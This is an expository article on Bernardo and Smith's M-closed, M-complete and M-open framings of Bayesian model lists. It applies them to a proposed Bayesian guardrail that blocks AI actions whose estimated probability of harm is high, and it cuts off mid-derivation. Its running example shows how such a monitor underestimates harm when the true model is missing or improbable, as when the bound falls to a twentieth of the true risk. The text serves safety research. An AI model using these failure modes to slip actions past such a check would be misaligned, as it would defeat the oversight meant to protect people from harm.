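# M-closed, M-complete and M-open: three framings of Bayesian model classes, and which one fits an AI system that estimates harm

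## Bayesian inference over a list of models

Bayesian inference revises probabilities as data arrive. An analyst who is unsure which model of the world to use lists rival models and gives each a probability before seeing the data. The analyst then raises or lowers those probabilities according to how well each model predicted what happened. Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys worked out this approach in papers from 1919 onwards, and it spread through statistics and machine learning in the 1990s, as Mattei recounts in *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019).

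The calculation only compares the listed models with one another, so the meaning of its results depends on how the list relates to the process that produced the data. In 1994 the statisticians José Bernardo and Adrian Smith named three possible relations. In the M-closed case, the true model is on the list. In the M-complete case, the analyst believes a fuller model but leaves it off the list because it is impractical to use. In the M-open case, the true model is missing and nobody can write it down. The distinction matters for AI safety because some researchers propose that an AI system should use this kind of inference to estimate the probability of harm before an action may go ahead.

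### From prior to posterior

Here, a model is a probability distribution over possible observations. Papers on AI harm often use "theory" for the same thing, and others use "hypothesis". The true model, or data-generating process, is the distribution the observations come from.

The analyst writes down a list of models $M_1, \dots, M_K$ and gives each a prior probability $P(M_k)$, which expresses how plausible it seems before the data. The priors add up to one. Once the data $D$ are in, each model has a likelihood $P(D \mid M_k)$, the probability it gave to the data that in fact occurred. Bayes's theorem combines the two into a posterior probability:

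$$P(M_k \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid M_k)\,P(M_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} P(D \mid M_j)\,P(M_j)}$$

The sum in the denominator runs only over the models on the list, so the posterior probabilities add up to one even if every model on the list predicted the data badly. Mattei spells out that $P(M_k \mid D)$ is the probability that $M_k$ is true given the data, the priors, and the assumption that one of the models on the list is true.

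If we divide the posterior of one model by that of another, the denominator cancels:

$$\frac{P(M_1 \mid D)}{P(M_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid M_1)}{P(D \mid M_2)} \times \frac{P(M_1)}{P(M_2)}$$

The left side is the posterior odds. The first ratio on the right is the Bayes factor, which measures how far the data shift the odds. The odds between two models do not depend on what else is on the list, so adding a third model lowers the probability of both without changing their ratio.

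Many models in practice have free parameters. A model might say that measurements follow a bell curve without fixing where the curve is centred. Such a model needs a second prior, over the parameter $\theta$, and its likelihood is then an average over that prior:

$$P(D \mid M_k) = \int P(D \mid \theta, M_k)\,P(\theta \mid M_k)\,d\theta$$

Statisticians call this average the marginal likelihood. It turns a family of distributions into a single distribution over data, so the definition of a model given above still fits. Computing it is the awkward part of the method, and *Efficient model exploration with the integrated nested Laplace approximation* (2026) still describes this as a difficult problem in practice.

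The marginal likelihood can also be very sensitive to choices that seem harmless. In *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) describe a parameter whose estimate probably lies between −1 and 1, with a bell-shaped prior of scale 10. That prior is nearly flat over the relevant range, and it remains so when the scale is widened to 100 or 1,000. But widening it divides the model's posterior probability by roughly 10 or 100, because the wider prior puts more of its weight on parameter values that predict the data badly.

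### Predicting with the whole list

After seeing the data, each model has a predictive distribution for the next observation $\tilde{y}$. For a model without free parameters that observes independent events, this is just the model itself. For a model with parameters it is an average over whatever the data have taught about them:

$$P(\tilde{y} \mid D, M_k) = \int P(\tilde{y} \mid \theta, D, M_k)\,P(\theta \mid D, M_k)\,d\theta$$

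An analyst who needs one prediction could keep the model with the highest posterior probability and drop the rest. Bayesian model averaging (BMA) keeps them all and mixes their predictions, with the posterior probabilities as weights:

$$P(\tilde{y} \mid D) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} P(\tilde{y} \mid D, M_k)\,P(M_k \mid D)$$

Other weights are possible. Stacking, for example, chooses them so that the mixture predicts held-out data as well as it can.

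The marginal likelihood itself has a reading in terms of prediction. For observations $y_1, \dots, y_n$ it factorises as

$$P(D \mid M_k) = P(y_1 \mid M_k)\,P(y_2 \mid y_1, M_k) \cdots P(y_n \mid y_1, \dots, y_{n-1}, M_k)$$

Each factor is the probability that the model assigned to an observation given only the earlier ones. A model therefore gains posterior weight by predicting the data, one step at a time, better than the other models do.

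### The log score and KL divergence

To say how much better, we need a way of scoring forecasts. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, describe a forecaster who states a distribution, waits for the outcome, and then pays a penalty that depends on both. A scoring rule is proper if the forecaster minimises the expected penalty by stating what he or she really believes. The log score is one such rule. If a forecast $q$ gave probability $q(y)$ to the outcome that occurred, the penalty is

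$$S(q, y) = -\ln q(y)$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. An outcome that the forecast held 90% likely costs 0.105 nats, and one it held 0.1% likely costs 6.9. The penalty grows without limit as the stated probability approaches zero. (Some authors, Yao and colleagues among them, drop the minus sign and treat higher scores as better. Here lower is better.)

The log score is the only proper score that is local, meaning that it depends only on the probability the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred, and not on how the forecast spread the rest over other outcomes. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, gives this as the usual reason for preferring it to the many other proper scores. The choice of score still matters. The true distribution does best in expectation under every proper score, but Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper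 scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently even with unlimited data.

The negative logarithm of the factorised marginal likelihood above is the model's total log score over the data. With equal priors, ranking models by posterior probability is therefore the same as ranking them by total log score.

Now suppose the data come from a distribution $p$ while the forecaster uses $q$. Even a forecaster who knew $p$ would pay something on average, because the outcomes are random. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is what the user of $q$ pays on top of that, as Dawid and Musio set out in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014):

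$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y)\,\bigl(-\ln q(y)\bigr) - \sum_y p(y)\,\bigl(-\ln p(y)\bigr) = \sum_y p(y) \ln \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping $p$ and $q$ generally changes the value, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. The first argument is the distribution that generates the data, so each outcome counts in proportion to how often it actually happens.

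### How the odds between two models move

These definitions give a simple rule for how fast evidence accumulates. Take two models without free parameters, $M_1$ and $M_2$, with probabilities $p_1(y)$ and $p_2(y)$, and let independent observations come from a true distribution $p^*$. Each new observation $y$ multiplies the posterior odds of $M_1$ against $M_2$ by $p_1(y)/p_2(y)$, which means that it adds $\ln\,(p_1(y)/p_2(y))$ to the log odds. To find the expected change we average over the true distribution, and we may insert $p^*(y)$ above and below because it cancels:

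$$\sum_y p^*(y) \ln \frac{p_1(y)}{p_2(y)} = \sum_y p^*(y) \ln \frac{p^*(y)}{p_2(y)} - \sum_y p^*(y) \ln \frac{p^*(y)}{p_1(y)} = \mathrm{KL}(p^* \| M_2) - \mathrm{KL}(p^* \| M_1)$$

So each observation shifts the expected log posterior odds towards the model with the smaller KL divergence from the truth, by the difference between the two models' divergences. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, state the same identity in terms of prediction: the difference between two models' KL divergences equals the difference between their expected log scores.

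The derivation doesn't require either model to be true. If $M_1$ is true, its divergence is zero and the log odds in its favour grow on average by $\mathrm{KL}(p^* \| M_2)$ per observation. If both are false, the log odds still grow roughly in proportion to the number of observations over a long run of data. *An inferential measure of dependence between two systems using Bayesian model comparison* (2024) derives the same linear growth for two false models that have parameters to estimate. The rule gives only the average change, so any single observation can push the odds the other way.

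Realizability is the assumption that the true model is on the list with positive prior probability. The prior must be positive because Bayes's theorem multiplies it by the likelihood, so a model that starts at zero stays at zero. Misspecification is the failure of realizability, meaning that no model on the list is the true one. For a model with parameters, the corresponding condition in Jewson is that no parameter value reproduces the distribution of the data. Jewson also warns that collecting more data generally does not cure misspecification, although in models with a fixed number of parameters it does reduce the influence of a badly chosen prior on those parameters.

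### A running example

A guardrail is a check that blocks a proposed action when its estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold, as in the experiments in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2024). A Bayesian guardrail computes that estimate from the models on its list, so the estimate will not properly reflect a danger that all of those models misrepresent or leave out.

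This small example uses invented numbers. An AI system repeatedly proposes the same kind of action, and each action ends normally, with a minor fault, or with harm. Model C is the true model, and models A and B are alternatives that an analyst might write down.

| Model | Normal | Minor fault | Harm | Expected cost of allowing | Expected cost of blocking | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
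| A | 0.90 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.999 | Allow |
| B | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 10.00 | 0.90 | Block |
| C (truth) | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 2.00 | 0.98 | Block |

Assume that allowing a harmful action incurs a loss of 100 and blocking a harmless one incurs a loss of 1. If the probability of harm is $p$, allowing the action has an expected loss of $100p$ and blocking it has an expected loss of $1 - p$. The usual rule in decision theory is to choose the option with the lower expected loss, which here means blocking whenever $p$ exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. The true probability of harm is 2%, so a guardrail that used C would block the action.

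Suppose first that the list holds only A and B, each with prior probability 0.5. Before any data, BMA gives a probability of harm of 0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.10, or about 5%, and the guardrail blocks the action. A normal outcome has probability 0.9 under A and 0.7 under B, so observing one raises the probability of A to 0.56 and lowers the harm estimate to 4.4%. If the first outcome had been a harm instead, the probability of B would have risen to 0.99 and the harm estimate to 9.9%.

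How the odds move in the longer run depends on the KL divergences from C:

$$\mathrm{KL}(C \| A) = 0.90 \ln \tfrac{0.90}{0.90} + 0.08 \ln \tfrac{0.08}{0.099} + 0.02 \ln \tfrac{0.02}{0.001} \approx 0 - 0.017 + 0.060 = 0.043$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(C \| B) = 0.90 \ln \tfrac{0.90}{0.70} + 0.08 \ln \tfrac{0.08}{0.20} + 0.02 \ln \tfrac{0.02}{0.10} \approx 0.226 - 0.073 - 0.032 = 0.121$$

Model A is the closer of the two, at 0.043 nats against 0.121, so the log odds move towards A by about 0.078 per observation on average. This happens even though A understates the probability of harm twentyfold and B overstates it only fivefold, because normal outcomes are much more common than harms. A normal outcome adds 0.25 to the log odds in A's favour, a minor fault subtracts 0.70, and a harm subtracts 4.6. One harm therefore cancels about 18 normal outcomes, but under C there are 45 normal outcomes for every harm,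 enough to outweigh the minor faults as well.

Adding C to the list would not change the odds between A and B. But C has a divergence of zero, so the log odds of C against A would grow by 0.043 per observation on average. An analyst who lists only A and B can carry out every step above correctly and get posterior probabilities that add up to one, and nothing in the formulas would show that C is missing. The analyst therefore has to ask whether C is on the list before interpreting those probabilities.

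## How the three framings are defined, and where authors disagree

Bernardo and Smith set out the three cases in chapter 6 of their textbook *Bayesian Theory* (1994). They called them "views", because each describes how an analyst regards the list of models. Gutiérrez-Peña (2022), in *Model selection as point estimation*, gives a compact restatement:

- **M-closed:** the analyst believes that one of the listed models is true.
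- **M-completed:** the analyst treats the listed models only as candidates for comparison, and judges them in the light of a separate model that expresses what he or she actually believes.
- **M-open:** the analyst again treats the listed models only as candidates, but has no separate belief model, perhaps for lack of time or competence to produce one.

Most later authors shorten "M-completed" to "M-complete". They call the separate model the "belief model" and the simpler models used in its place "surrogate models". In this version of the M-open view, the analyst doesn't have a true model, whether or not one exists. The reason may be just a deadline.

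### From beliefs to facts

Later definitions are more about the world and less about the analyst. Yao and colleagues credit theirs to Bernardo and Smith, to a 1999 paper by Key, Pericchi and Smith, and to Clyde and Iversen's *Bayesian Model Averaging in the M-Open Framework* (2013). Under these definitions, a case is M-closed if one of the listed models is true but the researchers don't know which. It is M-complete if the true model exists but is not on the list, and the researchers still use the listed models because they are easier to compute with or to explain. It is M-open if the researchers know that the true model is not on the list but cannot write it down, either because the task is too hard or because they lack the time, expertise or computing power.

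The two versions classify a case differently when the analyst is wrong. Suppose an analyst lists models A and B from the running example and believes that one of them is true, but the data come from C. This analyst takes the M-closed view in Bernardo and Smith's terms, although the case is not M-closed under Yao and colleagues' definition. A guardrail needs the factual version, because confidence in a list of models does not correct the harm estimate they produce. But the analyst has only beliefs to go on, so assigning a real case to one of the three classes is also an uncertain judgement.

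Clarke, Clarke and Yu (2013), in *Prediction in M-complete Problems with Limited Sample Size*, relax the factual requirement a little. They count a problem as M-closed if one can reasonably assume that the true model is on the list, at least in the sense that the error from misspecification is negligible compared with the other errors. The condition probably holds only in this form outside simulations and games of chance.

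Nold, Meinfelder and Kaplan (2024), in *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking*, use the terms more loosely, treating the framings as methods a researcher may choose between. They write that a researcher can adopt the M-closed framework as long as they can assign prior probabilities to the models. The M-open framework is for researchers who find such priors hard to justify and are also unconvinced by picking a single model in the M-complete way. This seems too permissive for judging a harm estimate, because anyone can assign priors to A and B, and doing so is no evidence that either is true. Nold and colleagues also observe that the usual software for BMA spreads the prior evenly over the models by default, on the assumption that the true model is among them. Someone who runs the software with those defaults has therefore made the M-closed assumption, perhaps without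 noticing.

### Does a true model exist in the M-open case?

Authors disagree mainly about the M-open case. Le and Clarke (2016), in *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings*, read Bernardo and Smith as holding that a true model exists in this case but that nobody can specify it. The wording that Gutiérrez-Peña gives does not go that far. Le and Clarke then adopt their own, stronger definition, under which a problem is M-open if nobody can even conceive of a true model for it. They argue that it is inappropriate to assume that a true model exists in that case.

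Le and Clarke want the stronger definition because it makes M-complete and M-open disjoint. In their account, an M-complete problem has a true model that people can imagine but cannot write down, or at least cannot use directly. If "M-open" meant only that a true model exists and nobody can specify it, a problem whose true model people can imagine but not write down would belong to both classes. Under the stronger definition, that problem is M-complete, and M-open covers only problems for which people cannot imagine a true model.

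Clarke and colleagues had made the same distinction three years earlier (Bertrand Clarke is an author of both papers). Their example of an M-open problem is the collected works of Shakespeare, treated as a sequence of letters. The sequence certainly had a source, but in their view it makes no sense to model how Shakespeare produced it. One can still use the first $n$ letters to predict the next one better than by guessing. Language models now do this very well, but on this view predicting the letters well does not make them true models of where the letters came from. Clarke and colleagues think the same of the nucleotide sequence of a chromosome and of a consumer's purchases over time.

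What hangs on this is the kind of reasoning that an analyst may use. Clarke and colleagues point out that if a true model exists, one can reason about it without knowing it, and they give the split between bias and variance as an instance. Suppose that outcomes follow $y = f(x) + \varepsilon$, where $f$ is the true relation between $x$ and the average outcome and $\varepsilon$ is noise with variance $\sigma^2$. An analyst estimates a predictor $\hat f$ from past data and uses it on a new case. Averaged over the data sets that might have arisen, the squared error is

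$$E\bigl[(y - \hat f(x))^2\bigr] = \sigma^2 + \bigl(E[\hat f(x)] - f(x)\bigr)^2 + \mathrm{Var}\bigl(\hat f(x)\bigr)$$

The middle term is the squared bias, which measures how far the predictor is off on average. The last term is the variance, which measures how much the predictor changes from one data set to another. An analyst who doesn't know $f$ cannot calculate the bias, but can still expect that a more flexible predictor will usually have less bias and more variance. If there is no $f$, the bias has no meaning, and neither do averages over data sets that a true process might have produced. The analyst can then only compare predictors on the observed data.

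The line is hard to apply in practice. Clarke and colleagues order the classes by complexity, from M-closed to M-open, and describe problems close to both borders of the M-complete class. An M-complete problem is effectively M-closed when a convenient model approximates the truth extremely well. Near the M-open border, reducing bias increases variance by about as much, so knowing that a true model exists doesn't help. They suggest that one of their simulations may be of this kind. Its target was the Doppler function, a wave that oscillates faster and faster towards zero. The researchers had chosen the function themselves, so a true model existed, but at moderate sample sizes, modelling it better near zero increased variance as much as it reduced bias.

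They also remark that an example Clyde used in 2012 is arguably a very complex M-complete problem rather than an M-open one. If specialists can disagree about whether a data set has a conceivable true model, the test depends a good deal on who applies it.

Zulj, Jin and Magnusson (2024), in *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators*, acknowledge that authors don't entirely agree on how to define M-complete and M-open, though they call the alternatives very similar. The wording is similar, but one important kind of case gets a different label depending on the definition, as the last column shows.

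| Definition | M-complete | M-open | A true model that people can imagine but nobody can write down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernardo and Smith, as Gutiérrez-Peña restates them | The analyst has a separate belief model | The analyst has no belief model | M-open |
| Yao and colleagues | The true model is off the list, and the listed models are more convenient | The true model is off the list, and nobody can write it down | M-open |
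| Le and Clarke | People can conceive of a true model but cannot write it down or use it directly | Nobody can conceive of a true model | M-complete |

What it means for a method to work "in the M-complete case" therefore depends on whose definition the author follows. Under Bernardo and Smith's definition, it implies that the analyst has a belief model, while under Le and Clarke's it may imply only that such a model is imaginable.

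### Why proofs need a true model

Zulj and colleagues follow Le and Clarke's definitions, and their paper shows what these mean for mathematical guarantees. It concerns stacking, which statisticians developed for lists that lack the true model. The authors want to show that it has what they call an oracle property. If $L_n(w)$ is the loss from using weights $w$, and $\hat w$ are the weights that stacking picks from $n$ observations, the property is

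$$\frac{L_n(\hat w)}{\inf_{w} L_n(w)} \to 1 \quad \text{in probability, as } n \to \infty$$

The denominator is the smallest loss that any permitted weights could achieve. So with enough data, stacking does about as well as the best permitted weights.

Any claim about convergence "in probability", or about what happens as $n$ grows, requires some probability distribution over the data. The authors therefore say that such an argument requires conceptualising the data-generating process, and they take M-complete as their working assumption. In their linear case, they suppose that each outcome is a sum of infinitely many contributing factors plus noise, while a candidate model uses only a limited number of variables. The proof can refer to the true process throughout, although no realistic list of candidate models could contain it.

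Le and Clarke's theorem about stacking has the same limit. It covers only M-complete problems, because in the M-open case there is no distribution under which anything could converge. People can still use stacking on M-open problems, as Clyde and Iversen did when they combined two incompatible kinds of model for data from a case-control study, which compares people who have a disease with people who don't. The combination predicted more accurately than the models that went into it, but one application doesn't guarantee the same result elsewhere. For a strictly M-open problem, the theorems show only what would happen if the data came from a process of the assumed kind.

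### What a model's probability can mean

The prior probability $P(M_k)$ also means something different in each framing. In the M-closed case, it is the analyst's degree of belief that $M_k$ is true. A prior of 0.5 on model A means the analyst thinks A is as likely as not to be the model that generates the data. The priors sum to one because the analyst is sure that exactly one listed model is true.

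An analyst in the M-complete case believes a fuller model and so believes that every model on the list is false. If priors are degrees of belief, each model's prior should be zero, and Bayes's theorem would then give zero divided by zero. The M-open analyst has no such fuller model but also treats the listed models only as candidates. Gutiérrez-Peña restates the point by saying that assigning probabilities to the models makes no sense under either view. Zulj and colleagues report that Clyde and Iversen agree, because a model's prior probability expresses the belief that this model represents the process behind the data.

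Clyde and Iversen's alternative draws on the distinction in decision theory between states of nature and actions. A state of nature is a fact the decision-maker doesn't know, such as whether it will rain, and an action is something they can choose, such as taking an umbrella. States have probabilities, and actions have expected losses. In the M-closed case, the identity of the true model is an unknown state. Outside it, Clyde and Iversen treat the models as part of the set of actions. Using model A then means choosing a way to predict, and one can assess how well that choice will turn out without asking whether A is true.

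If an analyst writes down a prior anyway, Le and Clarke suggest regarding it as "a sort of pseudo-belief". It is the weight the analyst would give the model before seeing any data if the model were an action for predicting what the data source will produce. More generally, they say, the weights only label the possible combinations of predictors, from which the analyst picks one.

Weights in this sense need not behave like probabilities. Le and Clarke take an example from Clyde with two models, one of which predicts the outcome from a variable $x_1$ and the other from an unrelated variable $x_2$. Suppose that both variables contribute equally to the outcome. If the weights have to add up to one, the best choice is one half each, and the combined prediction is half the size it should be. Weights of one and one give the right answer. Two rival hypotheses cannot both have probability one, but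 two partial predictors can both deserve full weight. Le and Clarke accordingly drop the requirement that the weights add up to one in most of their results, and they allow negative weights too. (This works for point predictions. A mixture of whole probability distributions, like the one in BMA, still needs non-negative weights that add up to one if it is to be a probability distribution for certain.)

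The computer's output is the same whichever meaning applies. In the running example, equal priors on A and B and one normal outcome gave A a weight of 0.56 and a harm estimate of 4.4%. If one of the two models is true, 0.56 is the probability that it is A, and 4.4% is the probability that someone with those priors should assign to harm. If neither is true, 0.56 reflects the starting weights and how well A has predicted so far compared with B. The 4.4% is then the output of a predictor, and the analyst needs some other reason to trust it. The analyst can still adopt Mattei's reading, which assumes that one of the listed models is true, but it is of little use to someone who rejects that assumption.

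### One list under three framings

A framing is a relation between a list of models, the world and an analyst, so the list alone does not determine which framing applies. The running example can fit any of the three.

Suppose first that the analyst lists A, B and C and gives each a prior of one third. The case is M-closed because the list includes the true model, C. After a normal outcome, the probabilities of A and C rise to 0.36 each, B's falls to 0.28, and the harm estimate becomes 3.6%. These probabilities are degrees of belief in the ordinary sense, even though the analyst cannot yet tell A from C.

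Now suppose that C comes from a detailed simulation. The analyst believes the simulation, but it takes an hour to assess one action and the guardrail must respond within a second, so the analyst lists only A and B. This is the M-complete case, and the analyst can run the simulation in advance to judge how well A and B would serve as surrogates.

If there is no simulation and nobody has thought of C, the list is still A and B, but the case is M-open by Bernardo and Smith's definition and by Yao and colleagues'. Le and Clarke's definition is harder to satisfy, because an analyst who thinks the three outcomes occur with fixed but unknown probabilities has already conceived of a true model. The analyst could even add a model with those probabilities as free parameters, and the list would then contain a true model. The example would be M-open by Le and Clarke's definition if, for instance, the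 harm depended on how people and other software react to the system's actions, and these reactions kept changing in ways for which nobody could imagine a true model.

The same list of A and B would be M-closed if B had generated the data. The classification can also change over time even if the world doesn't. If someone builds the simulation, the M-open case becomes M-complete, and a faster computer may later let the analyst add C to the list.

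For a system that estimates harm, whether someone has a believed model that yields numbers matters more than whether a true model exists in principle. If a model can be imagined but nobody can write it down, the guardrail has nothing to check its estimate against, so it is more useful here to class such cases as M-open, as Yao and colleagues do. Two questions are then enough to sort a case. Is the true model on the list? If not, can anyone compute, even slowly, with a fuller model that they believe?

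## M-closed: what follows when the true model is on the list

The running example is M-closed when A, B and C are all on the list, and this is the case where we can prove the most. The results below cover how the posterior changes as data arrive, how well BMA predicts, and how to put an upper limit on the true probability of harm. They all rely on realizability, and (R) marks each step that needs the true model to be on the list with a positive prior.

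Suppose the analyst thinks C is the least plausible of the three models and assigns priors of 0.45 to A, 0.45 to B and 0.10 to C. Suppose also that the outcomes come from a supervised trial in which every action goes ahead, so data keep arriving even when a guardrail would have blocked the action.

### The posterior settles on the true model

Take a list that is finite or countably infinite, meaning that one could number its models 1, 2, 3 and so on. No two models on it are the same distribution, and the observations are independent draws from the true model $M^*$. Write $D_n$ for the first $n$ observations. Then, with probability one,

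$$P(M^* \mid D_n) \to 1 \quad \text{as } n \to \infty$$

Statisticians call this posterior consistency. On a finite list, it holds because no two models are the same distribution (R), so the log odds of the true model against each rival rise on average with each observation. By the law of large numbers, these log odds grow without limit, and each rival's posterior probability goes to zero.

An infinite list needs a further argument, because each rival's probability could shrink toward zero while their combined probability does not. Joseph Doob supplied one in 1949. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) describes his justification as hardly even a sketch and gives the complete proof. The theorem treats the true model as drawn at random from the prior, and guarantees consistency for every model except, possibly, a set with total prior probability zero. Bengio and colleagues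 observe that on a countable list the guarantee covers every model with positive prior probability, because such a model cannot be among the exceptions (R).

This last step fails for models with continuous parameters, where each single parameter value has prior probability zero. Miller shows that a sensible prior can still confine the exceptions to a negligible set when the number of parameters is finite, but we cannot tell whether a given value is an exception. With infinitely many parameters, the set of exceptions can be very large. *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019) describes a different theorem, proved by Lorraine Schwartz in 1965, that guarantees consistency at every parameter value that meets its conditions. One condition is that the prior gives positive probability to every KL neighbourhood of the truth, meaning the set of distributions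 within a given small divergence of it.

Consistency describes the limit, and the posterior can take many observations to get close to it. In the running example, the odds of C to A start at 1 to 4.5, and the log odds rise by 0.043 nats per observation on average. At that rate, the two models are equally probable after about 35 observations, and C reaches a posterior of 95% after about 104. But nearly all the evidence for C over A comes from harms, which are rare. The chance that 100 actions cause no harm is $0.98^{100}$, or 13%. In such a run the odds of C fall further, since normal outcomes are equally likely under both models and minor faults favour A.

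### In what sense BMA is optimal

BMA does not have to wait for the posterior to settle. The probability that it gives to a whole data set is the sum of $P(M_k)\,P(D \mid M_k)$ over the list, and this sum cannot be smaller than any one of its terms. So for every model on the list,

$$\ln \frac{P(D \mid M_k)}{P_{\mathrm{BMA}}(D)} \le \ln \frac{1}{P(M_k)}$$

The left side is the amount by which BMA's total log score exceeds that of $M_k$. The inequality holds for any data from any source, so it does not yet use realizability. Now let $M_k$ be the true model and average over the data it generates (R). The left side becomes the total KL divergence of BMA's successive predictions from the true ones:

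$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} E\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(p^*_t \,\|\, q_t)\bigr] \le \ln \frac{1}{P(M^*)}$$

Here $p^*_t$ is the true distribution of observation $t$ given the earlier ones, and $q_t$ is BMA's prediction of it. The right side does not depend on $n$, so with a prior of 0.10 on C, BMA's total expected log loss is at most 2.3 nats more than that of someone who knew C was true, however long the trial runs. Someone who used A alone would have an expected excess loss above 2.3 nats by the 54th observation.

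Hutter, in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, builds several results on this bound. The observations need not be independent, because the proof makes no assumption about how they depend on one another. For any bounded loss, the extra expected loss from acting on BMA's predictions grows at most in proportion to the square root of the loss that someone who knew the true model would incur. BMA is also Pareto-optimal under several measures of performance, including expected total loss. This means that no other predictor does at least as well under every listed model and strictly better under at least one.

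*Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020) gives a result for any set of models, even an uncountable one. For any predictor, some weighted mixture of models from the set predicts nearly as well, whichever model in the set is true (R). The mixture's total expected log loss exceeds the predictor's by at most an amount that grows with the logarithm of the number of observations. The mixture's weights need not be the analyst's priors, so the theorem supports mixing in general more than any particular BMA.

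Averaging also has an advantage over picking the model with the highest posterior. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, note that error bounds for BMA tend to grow with the logarithm of $1/P(M^*)$, while bounds for the most probable model tend to grow with $1/P(M^*)$. For a true model with a prior of one in a thousand, $1/P(M^*)$ is 1,000 and its logarithm is about 6.9.

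These bounds hold on average over the data that might arise. For a single run, *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) mentions a simple conversion by Markov's inequality. In the example, this puts the total divergence at no more than 46 nats with probability at least 95%. The paper also proves a bound that grows more slowly as the required confidence rises. At 99.9% confidence, it gives about 234 nats, compared with 2,303 from the simple conversion.

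A guardrail has to get individual decisions right, and a limit on total divergence still allows some wrong ones. With the priors above, BMA starts with a harm estimate of 4.7%, and the guardrail would block the action. If the first 11 outcomes are all normal, which happens in 31% of trials when C is true, B loses most of its weight and the estimate drops to 0.91%, just under the blocking threshold of 0.99%. The guardrail would then allow an action whose true probability of harm is 2%. This estimate follows correctly from the analyst's priors, which give A far more weight than C. But people exposed to the harm would want a guarantee that holds when C is true, even though the analyst thought it unlikely.

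### A harm bound for independent data

Bengio and colleagues set out to provide such a guarantee in a paper in the 2025 proceedings of the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI). They motivate it with a committee of wise people whose theories fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. That member may be outvoted if the committee votes on whether an action is dangerous, but if the committee adopts the highest probability of harm that any member predicts, its estimate cannot be lower than the correct member's (R). Real theories are not equally plausible, so the bounds use posterior probabilities to determine which theories' predictions count.

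Let $x$ be the situation together with the proposed action, and let $h_k(x)$ be the probability of harm according to model $M_k$, given the data so far. For independent data, the guardrail picks the model

$$\tilde M = \arg\max_{M_k} \; P(M_k \mid D_n)\, h_k(x)$$

and uses that model's harm probability, $\tilde h(x)$, as its estimate. This choice favours models that are both plausible and alarming. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability one, there is some number $N$ such that from the $N$th observation onwards

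$$h^*(x) \le \tilde h(x)$$

where $h^*(x)$ is the harm probability under the true model. The proof takes one line once consistency is in place:

$$P(M^* \mid D_n)\,\tilde h(x) \;\ge\; P(\tilde M \mid D_n)\,\tilde h(x) \;\ge\; P(M^* \mid D_n)\,h^*(x)$$

The first inequality holds because, after enough data, the true model has the highest posterior (R). The second holds because $\tilde M$ maximises the product, and the true model is one of the candidates (R). Dividing both ends by $P(M^* \mid D_n)$, which is positive, gives the result (R).

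$N$ depends on which model is true and on the data that arrive, so nobody running the guardrail can tell whether $N$ has passed. Bengio and colleagues note that one can obtain rates of convergence under further assumptions about the prior and the models, but the theorem gives none.

The running example shows what can happen before then. Suppose the first 100 outcomes are 92 normal ones, 8 minor faults and no harm, which is about as many minor faults as one would expect in a run without harms. The posterior probabilities are 96.1% for A, 3.9% for C and almost zero for B. The product of posterior and harm probability is 0.00096 for A and 0.00078 for C. The guardrail therefore selects A and reports a "bound" of 0.1%, a twentieth of the true probability of harm. A single harm at this point would raise the posterior of C to 45% and correct the bound to 2%, but the guardrail was supposed to prevent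 that harm.

### A floor under the true model's posterior

An AI system's observations are rarely independent, because what it sees depends on what it did before. The second half of the paper therefore drops the independence assumption. Without it, the true model's posterior probability may not approach 1, but the paper shows that it is unlikely ever to fall far below its prior probability.

The argument follows the inverse posterior of the truth, $W_t = 1/P(M^* \mid D_t)$. When a new observation $y$ arrives, Bayes's theorem gives

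$$W_{t+1} = \frac{\sum_k P(M_k \mid D_t)\,P(y \mid D_t, M_k)}{P(M^* \mid D_t)\,P(y \mid D_t, M^*)}$$

To find the expected value, multiply by the true probability of each $y$ and add up. The true probability of $y$ is $P(y \mid D_t, M^*)$, which is also a factor in the denominator, so the two cancel (R). What remains is

$$E[W_{t+1} \mid D_t] = \frac{1}{P(M^* \mid D_t)} \sum_{y} \sum_k P(M_k \mid D_t)\,P(y \mid D_t, M_k) \;\le\; \frac{1}{P(M^* \mid D_t)} = W_t$$

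The double sum is the total probability BMA assigns to outcomes that are possible under the true model, so it is at most one. A quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its present value is called a supermartingale. If the data came from a process other than $M^*$, the terms would not cancel and $W_t$ could rise on average.

We can check this in the running example, where C starts at 0.10, so $W_0 = 10$. A normal outcome lowers $W$ to 9, a minor fault raises it to 17.8, and a harm raises it to 23.7, because B assigns harm a higher probability than C does. Under C these outcomes have probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, so the average of $W$ is exactly 10.

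The next step is Ville's inequality, which limits how high a non-negative supermartingale is ever likely to climb. Bengio and colleagues explain it with a share price. If holding a share never brings an expected gain, the chance that its price will ever rise by a factor of $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. Otherwise one could buy it, wait for the rise, sell, and make money on average. Applied to $W_t$, which starts at the finite value $1/P(M^*)$ (R), this gives

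$$P\Bigl(\text{for some } t,\; P(M^* \mid D_t) < \delta\, P(M^*)\Bigr) \le \delta$$

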